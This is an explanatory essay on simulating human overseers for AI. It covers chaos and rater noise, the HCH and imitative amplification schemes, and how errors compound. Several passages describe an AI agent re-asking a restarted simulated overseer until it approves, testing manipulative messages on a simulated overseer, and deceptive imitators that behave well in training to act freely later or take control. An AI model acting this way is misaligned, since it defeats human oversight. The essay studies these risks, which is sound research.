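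Aaronson thinks the weather probably has known odds. Suppose a supercomputer gives a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain date next year. Adding one butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly affect the 23%, which already averages over a huge number of possible histories. Brains might be different, because whether a single neuron fires could change a decision that affects the rest of someone's life.

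But a decision with permanent effects can still have known odds. Before the neuron fires, a forecaster can average over both possibilities, just as the supercomputer averages over possible histories of the weather. If the microscopic noise has known probabilities, then in principle so do the outcomes chaos produces from it. Aaronson's theory therefore has to assume that some of the brain's microscopic uncertainty has no probabilities, even in principle, and traces back to the state of the early universe. Aaronson remains skeptical of the theory and considers the underlying question about brains unsolved.

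Without that ingredient, chaos can still make the odds of each answer too hard to calculate. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to guarantee an error rate, but an accurate emulation can still produce answers with the right odds, because it never has to calculate them.

### Restarting the original person

Nolte and colleagues saved the exact state of their model of rat cortex, then ran it twice from that moment with different microscopic noise. Nobody can do this with a person, but if we could do it with Ben just as he starts to read a request, and his brain amplifies noise, the two runs would diverge and he would sometimes give different answers. Both would be equally his own. A company that employs Ben gets one of these answers and can't control which. If the company is right to rely on him anyway, it could rely equally well on a simulation that gives each answer with the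 same probability as he would.

Let P(a) be the probability that Ben gives answer a, and V(a) the value of what happens as a result. The expected value of using Ben is the sum of P(a) × V(a) over all possible answers. This sum doesn't depend on which answer he would actually have given today, so any simulation with the same probabilities has the same expected value. The same is true if a stands for a whole day's answers, as long as P includes how those answers vary together.

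The particular answer can still matter. Suppose a deletion would destroy important evidence, and the simulation approves it on a day when the real Ben would have refused. The company is then worse off than if it had asked the real Ben. But beforehand, it was equally likely that the real Ben would approve the deletion and the simulation would refuse it. Anyone who thinks a 40% chance of stopping the deletion is too low has a reason not to rely on either the real Ben or the simulation.

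The argument also justifies only those differences that microscopic noise could have caused. A restarted Ben keeps his training, his opinions and this morning's mood. If his odds of approving an email to all customers are 0.7 and the simulation's are 0.9, the simulation is wrong about him. Boffetta and colleagues distinguish between comparing two runs of a noisy system under the same noise and under different noise, and the two comparisons can give very different results. The second is the fair one for a simulated overseer, so the simulation may differ from Ben no more than two runs of Ben would differ from each other.

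The choice of starting moment can also make a copy unrepresentative. If engineers scan Ben on a permissive morning and restart the copy from that scan for every request, it will approve 90% of deletions, although the real Ben averages 60% over the year. Polling a thousand copies from that scan wouldn't help, because they would all start in the same mood. The restart argument compares runs that begin from the same state, while a company that employs Ben sees him in many different states. The engineers would need scans from different days, or a copy whose mood varies as his does.

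Restarting a copy also creates a risk that the real person doesn't pose. Ana approves only 20% of requests to email the whole customer list. If an AI agent asked her ten times in a row, she would remember the earlier requests and probably become suspicious. A copy that starts from the same saved state each time remembers none of them. If its answers are independent, an agent that asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one approval. The company can prevent this by keeping the first answer, but it would also have to recognize reworded versions of the request.

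AI Impacts suggests that chaos could make people harder to manipulate, because an AI couldn't reliably test its messages on a simulated person before sending them to the real one. That protection is much weaker when the simulated person makes the decision, because the AI can test its messages on the system it wants to influence.

### When the exact answer matters

Some schemes do depend on the answer a particular person actually gives. One way to train a simulator is to have it predict what Ben will say and reward it when he later says the same thing. A simulator with Ben's exact odds then loses to one that always gives his most common answer. The trainer can avoid this by asking for a probability instead. Suppose Ben approves with probability p, the program states a probability q, and its penalty is the squared difference between q and the result, counted as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.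 The average penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term comes from Ben's own variability. When p is 0.6, this term is 0.24 whatever probability the program gives, so the program scores best by giving 0.6. Because Ben's answers are unpredictable, the trainer needs more of them to tell good programs from bad ones, but the unpredictability no longer favors the wrong program.

A program can still do well on this test while missing something it could have learned. If Ben alternates between mornings when the probability is 90% and mornings when it is 30%, a program that always predicts 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.24, while one that detects his mood has an average penalty of 0.15. Aaronson therefore puts the burden on forecasters to show that their probabilities don't merely reflect ignorance of something they could have measured. This is especially hard to show for events that happen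 only once.

Better scoring doesn't help when a reward depends on predicting one real choice correctly. In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that Aaronson discusses, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a second one that holds a thousand dollars. A predictor that knew only the player's odds would sometimes fill the box for someone who then took both. AI Impacts raises the same difficulty for bargains between parties who can't communicate and must each predict whether the other will cooperate. These arrangements can work only when chaos doesn't determine the choice, as when a player has a firm policy of always taking one box.

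A company may also need Ben's actual consent, perhaps because a contract requires him to approve each deletion personally. The company would then still have to ask him, because a simulation with exactly his odds could make equally good decisions but would have a 48% chance on any given day of giving a different answer from his.

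## How much does a person's judgment change when the same question is asked twice?

When people judge a difficult case again days or weeks later, they often change their answer. Raters who judged contested texts or pairs of AI answers twice gave the same answer two thirds to three quarters of the time. They usually agreed with themselves more than with other people, but sometimes only slightly more.

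A simulation of one person should reproduce the lasting differences between that person's judgment and other people's, but it only needs to match how often the person's answers change from day to day.

### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose Ana and Chloe score an AI system's answers out of ten, and Chloe gives one answer two points more than Ana does. Chloe may be more generous in general. She may instead particularly like answers that cite their sources, as this one does. Or she may be in a good mood today and would score it lower tomorrow. The first two differences would recur if both women scored the answer again, so they belong to the stable signal. The third is occasion noise, the variation between occasions in one person's judgment of the same case. *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, treats all three as unwanted variation in professional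 judgment.

Researchers can't isolate occasion noise if each person judges each case only once. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS, for example, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

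*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for 2021. The committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions. The figure falls to 16% if decisions that a committee had marked as borderline count as agreement. The committees agreed much less about rare decisions. One flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. An overseer who has to catch the occasional dangerous request faces a similar task.

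Neither experiment shows how often individual reviewers would have disagreed with themselves. Cortes and Lawrence modeled about 6,000 scores from 2014, treating each score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general generosity (0.24), and a remainder (1.27). They interpret the remainder as the reviewer's subjective opinion of that paper, but no reviewer scored the same paper twice, so it also contains occasion noise.

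Let F be the variance of shared quality, B that of general generosity, P that of reviewers' lasting reactions to particular papers, and E that of occasion noise. If the four vary independently, two people who score the same cases should have scores that correlate at

F / (F + B + P + E)

while one person who scores the same cases twice should have scores that correlate at

(F + B + P) / (F + B + P + E)

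In the 2014 data, P and E add up to 1.27. Two reviewers' scores should then correlate at 0.46, regardless of how that total is split between P and E. One reviewer's repeated scores, however, would correlate perfectly if the total were all lasting opinion (P), at 0.77 if half of it were, and at 0.54 if it were all occasion noise (E). Second scores from the same reviewers would therefore have revealed the split. Half the average squared difference between a person's two scores also estimates E directly.

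### Showing people the same thing twice

Psychologists ask the same question twice to measure noise in perception. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* describes a typical "double-pass" experiment. In each block of 50 trials, the last 25 repeat the images from the first 25 in a new order. The experimenter counts how often an observer gives the same answer both times and how often the answers are correct. The second count is needed because someone who finds the task easy will repeat most answers by being right both times.

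The standard model assumes that an observer's choice depends on the sum of two quantities. One comes from the image and is the same both times, while the other is internal noise, which takes a new random value at each showing. Researchers express the internal noise, σ, as a multiple of the variation that the images cause. In the simplest case, where neither answer is more common overall, the model implies that an observer repeats an answer with probability

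1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(1/(1 + σ²))

An observer repeats about 80% of answers when their internal noise is half as large as the variation from the images, 67% when the two are equally large, and 56% when the noise is twice as large.

The method also works for more complex judgments. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies it to recognizing words, and *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* applies it to judging how certain or honest a speaker sounds. The second kind of judgment often has no known correct answer, so the experimenters counted how often listeners chose the first of two recordings instead of how often they answered correctly. This let them correct for listeners who simply favored the first recording or the second.

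Some of the noise begins outside the brain. *Noise in Cognition* notes that the number of photons reaching the eye from the same image varies randomly, so two showings are never quite identical. The review also describes how people's accuracy in telling two stimuli apart rises smoothly as the difference between them grows. This fits the earlier calculation, in which scrambling Ben's neural activity rarely changed his answer unless the decision was close.

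A double-pass experiment gives people little time to learn or change their minds between showings. But most of these experiments test quick decisions about simple stimuli, while an overseer may spend an hour reading a report.

### Raters who judge the same text again

Researchers who collect human labels for training language models seldom check whether a labeler gives the same answer when asked again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (*Consistency is Key*, 2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported such a check. They also ran an experiment with four tasks, including spotting offensive language and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they picked 50 texts that earlier labelers had disagreed about. Sixteen people labeled all the texts twice, two weeks apart.

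On average, these people repeated 74.2% of their own labels, and pairs of them agreed on 66.7%. The most consistent person repeated 81.5% of labels and the least consistent 67.5%, so the inconsistency did not come from a few careless people.

The variance calculation also works for yes/no labels, with the rate of disagreement in place of the squared difference. Two different people judging whether a text was offensive disagreed 31.7% of the time, and one person disagreed with their own earlier label 25.6% of the time. Occasion noise therefore accounts for about four fifths of the disagreement between people (25.6/31.7 = 0.81). This is a rough estimate from a small experiment, and it counts careless clicking as occasion noise. But it suggests that a simulation of one rater could gain little on this task by learning how that rater differs from the others.

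Individual differences mattered more when the same people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Two people disagreed 41.4% of the time, and a person disagreed with their own earlier label 27.4% of the time, so occasion noise accounts for only about two thirds of the disagreement.

Raters occasionally agree with themselves less than with other people. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), raters scored machine translations and repeated the task two months later. Their two sets of scores correlated at 0.40, while scores from two different groups of raters correlated at 0.48. This can't happen in the simple variance model if everyone is equally noisy, because a person's lasting opinions can only add to self-agreement. Perhaps the raters took less care the second time, or the other group was more careful.

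#### People who rate AI answers

Recent experiments with people who rate AI answers give similar results, though few people took part in the repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated their preference 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", but only 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to use in training or testing a model that predicts people's choices.

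In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale. Each person rated three of the pairs again later in the same session, after at least 12 others. Their first and second ratings of overall similarity were the same in 16 of 24 cases and never differed by more than one point. Ratings from two different people were within one point of each other only 78% of the time. When the two answers were identical, and the correct rating was therefore obvious, people gave the highest similarity rating in 46 of 48 cases.

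Larger datasets contain some accidental repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for cases where one person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of the 683 pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100.

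Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 pairs of inconsistent ratings in which a person had rated exactly the same exchange twice. They attribute 25 of these to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion but had to give a number anyway, and another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, depending on what came to mind. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the sample included only large inconsistencies.

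### Why the second answer differs

The results depend on how long people wait before answering again. After a short gap, they may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which consistency fell as the gap grew. One compared gaps ranging from minutes to days, and the other compared gaps of one week, two weeks and a month.

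Slow changes in mood are another possible explanation, besides fading memory. Suppose again that Ben approves 90% of deletions on half of his mornings and 30% on the others. If the company asks him about the same deletion twice in one morning, he gives the same answer 70% of the time, even if he has forgotten the first request. If it asks on two mornings chosen at random, this falls to 52%. A test within one session therefore misses any variation from slow changes in mood.

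People can also learn between the two judgments. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, labeled about 175 others over two weeks, and then labeled the first 30 again. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, while agreement between different people was about 0.32. Self-agreement was 0.51 for experts in psychology and communication and 0.39 for the rest.

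Many of the changes seem to have been improvements. The annotators often replaced broad labels with more specific ones, and a language model given 30 labeled examples did slightly better with the later labels than with the earlier ones. A simulation trained on the early labels would therefore copy habits the annotators had since dropped.

Changes can also follow a pattern without any clear improvement. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. On a scale like the previous one, self-agreement was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain this. In two of the myths,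 the expert often used the same label one step earlier or later in the story than before. This is only one person, but it shows that consistency can differ greatly between parts of a judgment, which a single overall figure would not reveal.

Circumstances may push many raters in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether a rater's condition while working shifts their labels systematically. If a whole team becomes more lenient at the end of a long shift, for example, averaging their answers won't remove the effect.

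None of these experiments can identify chaos as the cause of a changed answer, because an answer could change for many reasons. Repeated questions can still show where chaos makes little difference. If someone gives the same answer every time, and isn't just remembering it, any chaos in their brain isn't changing that answer.

### The retest ceiling

Occasion noise limits how well anyone can predict a person's next answer. The retest ceiling is the best score any predictor can reach, given how closely the person's repeated answers agree. A good predictor can beat the rate at which people repeat their own answers, although researchers sometimes treat that rate as the ceiling. For example, Ben repeats his answer about deletions only 52% of the time, but a program that always predicts approval is right 60% of the time. His earlier answer is a worse guide because it also contains occasion noise.

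*The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* gives the exact limits for questions with two possible answers. If a person repeats a proportion x of their answers, the ceiling lies between x and

(1 + √(2x − 1)) / 2

The ceiling on prediction accuracy is highest if the person is equally unsure about every question, and lowest if they are certain about some and effectively toss a coin on the rest. For someone who repeats 75% of their answers, it is between 75% and 85%. For numerical scores, a perfect predictor of the stable part of a person's judgment would correlate with one set of their answers at the square root of the correlation between the two sets. The translation raters' self-correlation of 0.40 therefore implies a ceiling of about 0.63.

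How consistently people answer matters when researchers report a simulation's accuracy as a share of that consistency. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier project whose digital twins, language models given information about real individuals, matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. Such a ratio can exceed 100%, because a person's own consistency isn't the upper limit on a simulation's accuracy. A program with no information about the individual can also score well if most people answer the questions the same way.

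Measured self-agreement also depends on how answers are scored. Toubia and colleagues had 2,058 Americans repeat 88 questions from their survey at least two weeks after first answering them. The questions included a choice between lotteries and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. Average self-agreement was 81.7%, but this figure includes partial credit for answers close to the first one. On a sliding scale, a second answer that is a fifth of the scale away from the first scores 80%, and two random positions would score 67% on average. The 81.7% therefore can't be compared directly with the 74.2% in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, where only an identical label counted as agreement.

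A ceiling also applies only if the predictor knows nothing about the particular occasion. A program that can tell Ben's permissive mornings from his strict ones can predict his answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for a program that can't. Some of what looks like noise in a retest may therefore be predictable from information the researchers didn't record.

#### When variation isn't error

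It is also a mistake to treat all occasion noise as error. In a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters judged requests 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were only error scattered evenly around people's true opinions, removing those raters should have left the average roughly unchanged. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale itself, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer who discards inconsistent raters may also be discarding the more permissive ones.

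*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that several labels for the same text can be plausible, and prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. One person's differing answers on different days can also all be plausible. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. Cortes and Lawrence argue that some inconsistency can be useful when mistakes are inevitable, because it can stop reviewers from rejecting the same kind of good paper every time.

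Asking people to reconsider their reasons can help separate mistakes from legitimate variation. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 items, explained their labels, and later checked their own and one another's explanations. They found errors of their own on 188 items, though the researchers had chosen the items because people were likely to disagree on them. Some variation remained after these checks. A simulation that always gives a person's most common answer can reach the retest ceiling while losing that variation along with the mistakes.

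## Does imitative amplification need one particular person's answers?

Imitative amplification needs a model that gives each possible answer with roughly the same probability as a suitable person would. The model doesn't have to reproduce the answers that person would have given on a particular day, and it isn't usually trained to. The main disputes about the scheme are about what happens when the imitation is imperfect, and most of them would remain even if people were perfectly predictable.

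### A person who can consult themselves

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, whose title spells out the acronym HCH, Pace quotes Christiano's original definition. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions by "perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer" if he had the machine. The imitated Hugh therefore has the machine too, and so on without end.

The definition describes a tree of questions. Suppose Ben must decide whether a large software update is safe to install. He can't read all of it, so he asks smaller questions, such as whether it changes who can log in or whether it sends data outside the company. Each question goes to a simulated Ben, who splits it into smaller questions for further simulated Bens. Those at the bottom get questions small enough to answer alone, and each simulated Ben passes his answer back to the Ben who asked. If every Ben above the bottom level asks ten questions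 and there are five levels below the real Ben, the tree contains 111,110 simulated Bens, none of whom has to understand the whole update.

The tree has to end somewhere, because if Ben passes on every question unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody works out an answer. The definition then doesn't determine an answer. A machine that always outputs yes satisfies it, because Ben would relay the yes, and so does one that always outputs no.

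Variation in Ben's answers doesn't cause this problem. Suppose he relays the machine's answer with probability r, and otherwise decides for himself and says yes with probability p. The machine's own probability of saying yes, h, must then satisfy

h = r × h + (1 − r) × p

If r is below 1, the only solution is h = p. HCH is then well defined, but it is a set of probabilities instead of one fixed answer.

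### From the tree to a training procedure

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering a question with the help of a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), give the human the improved M, and repeat. If M stops changing, it answers as a human with access to M would, which is the definition of HCH. Hubinger notes that reaching this point would take infinite data, model size and training time.

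Christiano and colleagues describe a model that starts out giving random answers, so the human gets no useful help and can answer only simple questions. The model learns to copy those answers. The human can then split slightly harder questions into simple ones and combine the model's answers, and the model learns to produce the combined answer directly. Each round adds only one level of splitting, so nobody builds the whole tree of questions, and the trained model may reach its answers in a completely different way.

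The human therefore teaches the model only how to split questions and combine answers. In five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, the system needed tens of thousands of examples of this, whereas learning directly from correct answers took tens of millions. Christiano and colleagues expect splitting to remain easier to learn in realistic tasks, although learning a real person's decisions would take far more examples than learning those of the hand-coded algorithm they used. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists amplification among the methods proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it is still unclear which tasks can usefully be split up.

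### What the model learns to match

If Ben might answer differently on another run, "perfectly imitating" him could mean either trajectory fidelity or person-level fidelity. The real Ben never sees most of the questions in the tree, so trajectory fidelity usually has no actual answer to match. The forum post *predicting hch using expert advice* treats a person as a function that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer, which makes person-level fidelity the goal.

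Training by imitation has the same target. The usual penalty, called log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. If Ben says yes with probability p and the model gives yes a probability of q, the average penalty is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Like a squared penalty, this is lowest when q = p. Suppose Ben says yes 80% of the time. The average penalty is 0.50 for a model that gives yes a probability of 0.8, 0.69 for one that gives it 0.5, and 0.93 for one that gives it 0.99. Being nearly certain of Ben's usual answer is therefore worse than treating the question as a coin toss. Language models write longer answers one word at a time, and the penalties for the words add up. The total is lowest when the model gives every complete answer the same probability as Ben does.

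Each recorded answer comes from one occasion, but an imitator can learn the probabilities of different answers from many of them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that in tasks with many steps, an imitator trained with log loss approaches the expert's whole distribution of behavior as the number of demonstrations grows, even if the expert acts partly at random. Their main results assume that one of the models available to the training process matches the expert exactly, which is a strong assumption when the expert is a person.

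Variability in an expert's behavior, whether from chaos or anything else, does increase the number of demonstrations needed to imitate them. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the upper bound on the performance gap between imitator and expert shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. For a variable expert, it may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bound can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

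A developer can also train the model to always give Ben's most common answer. The most basic form of imitation learning, as Foster and colleagues describe it, favors such a model because it only counts how often the model's action differs from the expert's.

### Three imitators in the same tree

Suppose the question Ben answers yes to 80% of the time is whether an encryption tool is safe, and it comes up in nine branches of the tree. One imitator samples, so each simulated Ben independently has an 80% chance of saying yes. Another always gives Ben's most likely answer. A third replays a recording of what the real Ben said on one occasion. The table shows the probability that the whole tree answers yes, depending on how it uses the nine answers.

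| Rule for the final answer | Sampler | Most likely answer | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one of the nine answers | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Follow the majority | 98% | 100% | 80% |
| Say yes only if all nine do | 13% | 100% | 80% |

The sampler and a recording from a randomly chosen day are indistinguishable when tested on a single answer, but they can behave very differently inside the tree.

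Whether the sampler or the recording is faithful to Ben depends on where the 80% comes from. If chaos or noise in his brain makes his answer vary each time, nine restarted Bens would answer independently, and the sampler is right. But the 80% may instead reflect the model's limited information about Ben. He may have a firm opinion about the tool, which the model gives an 80% chance of being favorable. Nine real Bens would then all agree, as they do with the recording, and the sampler would wrongly make them disagree.

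*Predicting HCH using expert advice* gives a similar example with two questions. Suppose a model can predict that a person would say yes to exactly one of them, but not which one. Giving each a 50% chance of a yes is reasonable, and no single answer could show that it is wrong. But if the model draws the two answers independently, half the time it produces two yeses or two noes, which the person would never do. Testing several questions together would help, but according to the post this becomes impractical, because a large tree depends on patterns across more answers than anyone could check.

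The post suggests accepting the problem. Each simulated Ben would be a "clone" with a slightly different personality, drawn from the range of people Ben might be, given the model's information about him. The tree would then be a collaboration among people very much like Ben, rather than HCH for Ben himself. According to the post, Christiano was optimistic that this would be useful but pessimistic about predicting true HCH with all its correlations. Even if Ben were perfectly predictable, the clones would still differ, but only because the model lacks information about his stable opinions.

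### When the model can't match the person

Matching probabilities can also lead to absurd results if the model can't do what the person does. In Christiano's *Against mimicry*, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; otherwise the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. Its user would want it to succeed slowly, but the person never stacks the blocks slowly, so the robot matches the person most often by failing every time.

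Log loss doesn't prevent this. Since the robot can't stack the blocks quickly, it gets a huge penalty for the person's fast successes whatever it does. It can reduce only the penalty for the other 5% of cases, and the best way to do that is to always fail.

A language model could have similar trouble imitating a person who usually gives an expert explanation but occasionally writes "I'm not sure". If the model can't produce the explanation, it may learn to write "I'm not sure" far too often. In amplification, the model is likely to be unable to match what it imitates, because it always imitates a person assisted by several copies of itself, and that team should be more capable than the model.

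Christiano concludes that imitation therefore loses its main attraction, the promise that the AI "never does anything you wouldn't do". The fallback is to have the AI maximize something, such as a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior. But maximizing a score has its own dangers, so Christiano also wants to look for ways to repair direct imitation. One compromise is to let an AI maximize a score but penalize it for departing from a learned imitation of someone trustworthy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this is not a reliable safeguard for an advanced system.

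Chaos doesn't cause this problem. Even if the person stacked the blocks successfully every time, neither a slow success nor a failure would match the person's behavior, so imitation would give the robot no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Imperfect copies in large numbers

Some critics who debated the scheme with Hubinger and Christiano were willing to trust exact copies of a suitable person, but doubted that anyone would have them in time. A copy could behave like Ben in every conversation people examined and still have flaws they couldn't detect. A large tree would put such copies in situations the real Ben has never been in, and give a rare harmful answer many chances to occur. The critics also argued that a program able to copy human thought so precisely would have to be extremely capable, so developers would need to control a dangerous AI before they could build the safe one.

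Hubinger agrees that a model isn't safe to amplify just because it behaves like the person, and puts more weight on what the model is trying to do. The overview of 11 proposals separates whether the training objective is good from whether the trained model is pursuing it. A model might give Ben's answers during training because it aims to imitate him or because those answers serve some other goal, and only a model that aims to imitate him could be trusted with new questions.

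Hubinger therefore adds regular inspections to the scheme. A person assisted by an earlier version of the model checks the new version for deception, by using tools to examine its internal workings and by testing it on inputs designed to provoke bad behavior. It may be easier to check only that the model chooses its answers by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, without regard to their consequences. Hubinger acknowledges that a deceptive model might still escape detection.

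Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are more optimistic. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did so would be an obviously poor imitation. They also respond to several arguments that imitators might have hidden aims. Krueger, for example, warns in the post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a model trained to imitate human decisions can be expected to learn the planning behind them, and might start planning for itself. As Cohen and Hutter present the worry, "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler rule to learn than "achieve it as a human would". They reply that human planning looks nothing like seizing all available resources to ensure success, so a capable imitator could easily tell the two apart.

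Cohen and Hutter also consider a hidden planner that cooperates during training so that it can act freely later. A model with such a planner must also contain a part that predicts what the human would do. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's output, which doesn't require a planner. Training should therefore tend to replace the planner with something simpler or more useful, though they admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

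Their argument is weaker for amplification than for imitating one person. A tree of 100,000 simulated Bens isn't a human, and nobody has seen how such a tree behaves. The fact that no human has ever taken control of humanity is therefore weak evidence about what a faithful imitation of the tree would do.

An imitator that can ask the real person for help has a firmer guarantee. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator in charge. Requests for help also quickly become rare. The guarantee is about probabilities, so nobody has to predict what the person will do on a given occasion.

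Hidden aims and unfamiliar situations would be just as worrying if Ben gave the same answer every time. But chaos makes the copy harder to check, because an answer that differs from Ben's could come from either a flaw in the copy or his normal variation.

### Bad days and blind spots

A faithful copy of Ben also has his lapses of attention. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who behaves well at most steps of a task but sometimes does something else at random. Ordinary imitation copies the lapses too. Recovering the good behavior from recordings of a long task is very hard, because almost every recording contains a lapse. If the expert lapses at 10% of steps, only about one in 38,000 recordings of a 100-step task has none. The number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, at a similar rate.

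Sriraman and colleagues prove that the learner needs far less data if it attempts the task itself and asks the expert, who still has lapses, what to do at each point it reaches. The number of attempts it needs grows at most with about the square of the task's length. In experiments on adding 31 numbers and on school math problems, the method also did much better than learning from recordings when the expert was very noisy. Those experts were programs, and the proof for lapses of an unknown kind assumes that, apart from the lapses, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Amplification could still use the idea by having Ben go through transcripts produced by his "human predictor", the model trained to take over his role, and say what he would have done at each point.

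A perfectly predictable Ben would have no random lapses, but he would still have blind spots. If he always overlooks a certain kind of security flaw, every faithful copy of him does too. If he overlooks it 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine independent copies misses it 73% of the time, which is worse than Ben alone. Voting makes the rarer answer even rarer, even when that answer is correct. In the encryption example, the same vote reduced the chance of his less common answer from 20% to 2%.

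As Hubinger points out, the safety of HCH therefore depends heavily on which people it contains and how they approach their work. They don't all have to be the same person. Adding a few copies of Ana, who might notice the flaw, could help more than another thousand copies of Ben.

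## How do small errors in simulated judgments add up over a long computation?

In the worst case, small errors add up in proportion to the number of judgments, so a simulation that is nearly perfect on each question can be useless after ten thousand questions. Most procedures do better, by an amount that depends on how much any single answer affects the result and on whether the simulated judges make the same mistakes.

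### The worst case

Suppose a procedure asks Ben n yes/no questions, some of which depend on his earlier answers, and then approves or refuses a software update. Engineers replace him with a simulation whose probability of saying yes is never off by more than ε, given the question and everything that came before it. To see how far the outcome can drift, imagine replacing Ben one answer at a time, starting with the last. Each replacement changes the probability that the procedure approves the update by at most ε. After all n replacements, that probability has changed by at most

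nε

With ε = 0.001 and 100 questions, the limit is 0.1. With 10,000 questions the formula gives 10, which is useless as a limit because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. For the tree of 111,110 simulated Bens described earlier, ε would have to be below one in a million to keep the limit at 0.1.

The bound concerns only probabilities, so the day-to-day disagreements between Ben and a copy with the right odds don't count towards it.

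Those probabilities must account for earlier answers. If Ben has already approved nine deletions this morning, it is almost certainly one of his permissive mornings, and the probability that he approves a tenth is 0.9. A simulation that always uses his long-run average of 0.6 is then off by 0.3, even if it looked accurate when engineers tested it on single questions.

### Fatal errors and close calls

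Some procedures come very near the worst case because later steps can't cancel out an earlier mistake. If a plan has 1,000 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, a simulation that makes a mistake at 0.1% of steps will fail about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 100 steps, it will fail 9.5% of the time, just under the worst-case limit of 10%.

Errors in close decisions do much less damage. Suppose the procedure asks 10,000 questions on which Ben is evenly split, and the simulation answers yes 50.1% of the time instead of 50%. It will give about 10 extra yeses, but Ben's own total varies by about 50 from one run to the next. The error therefore can't change the probability of any verdict much, whatever rule turns the answers into a verdict. For questions like these, Pinsker's inequality limits the change to about ε√n, where ε is the error per question and n is the number of questions.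 That limit is 0.1 here, whereas the general bound gave no guarantee.

The same ε of 0.001 is far more serious on 10,000 questions that Ben never gets wrong. The simulation makes about ten mistakes where he would have made none, and a single mistake may ruin the result.

The dangerous errors are rare lapses on questions the person would reliably get right, and a simulation that makes them has failed to capture something stable about the person's judgment. This is mildly reassuring about chaos, which is most likely to change a person's answer when the decision is close.

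### A debate about probabilities

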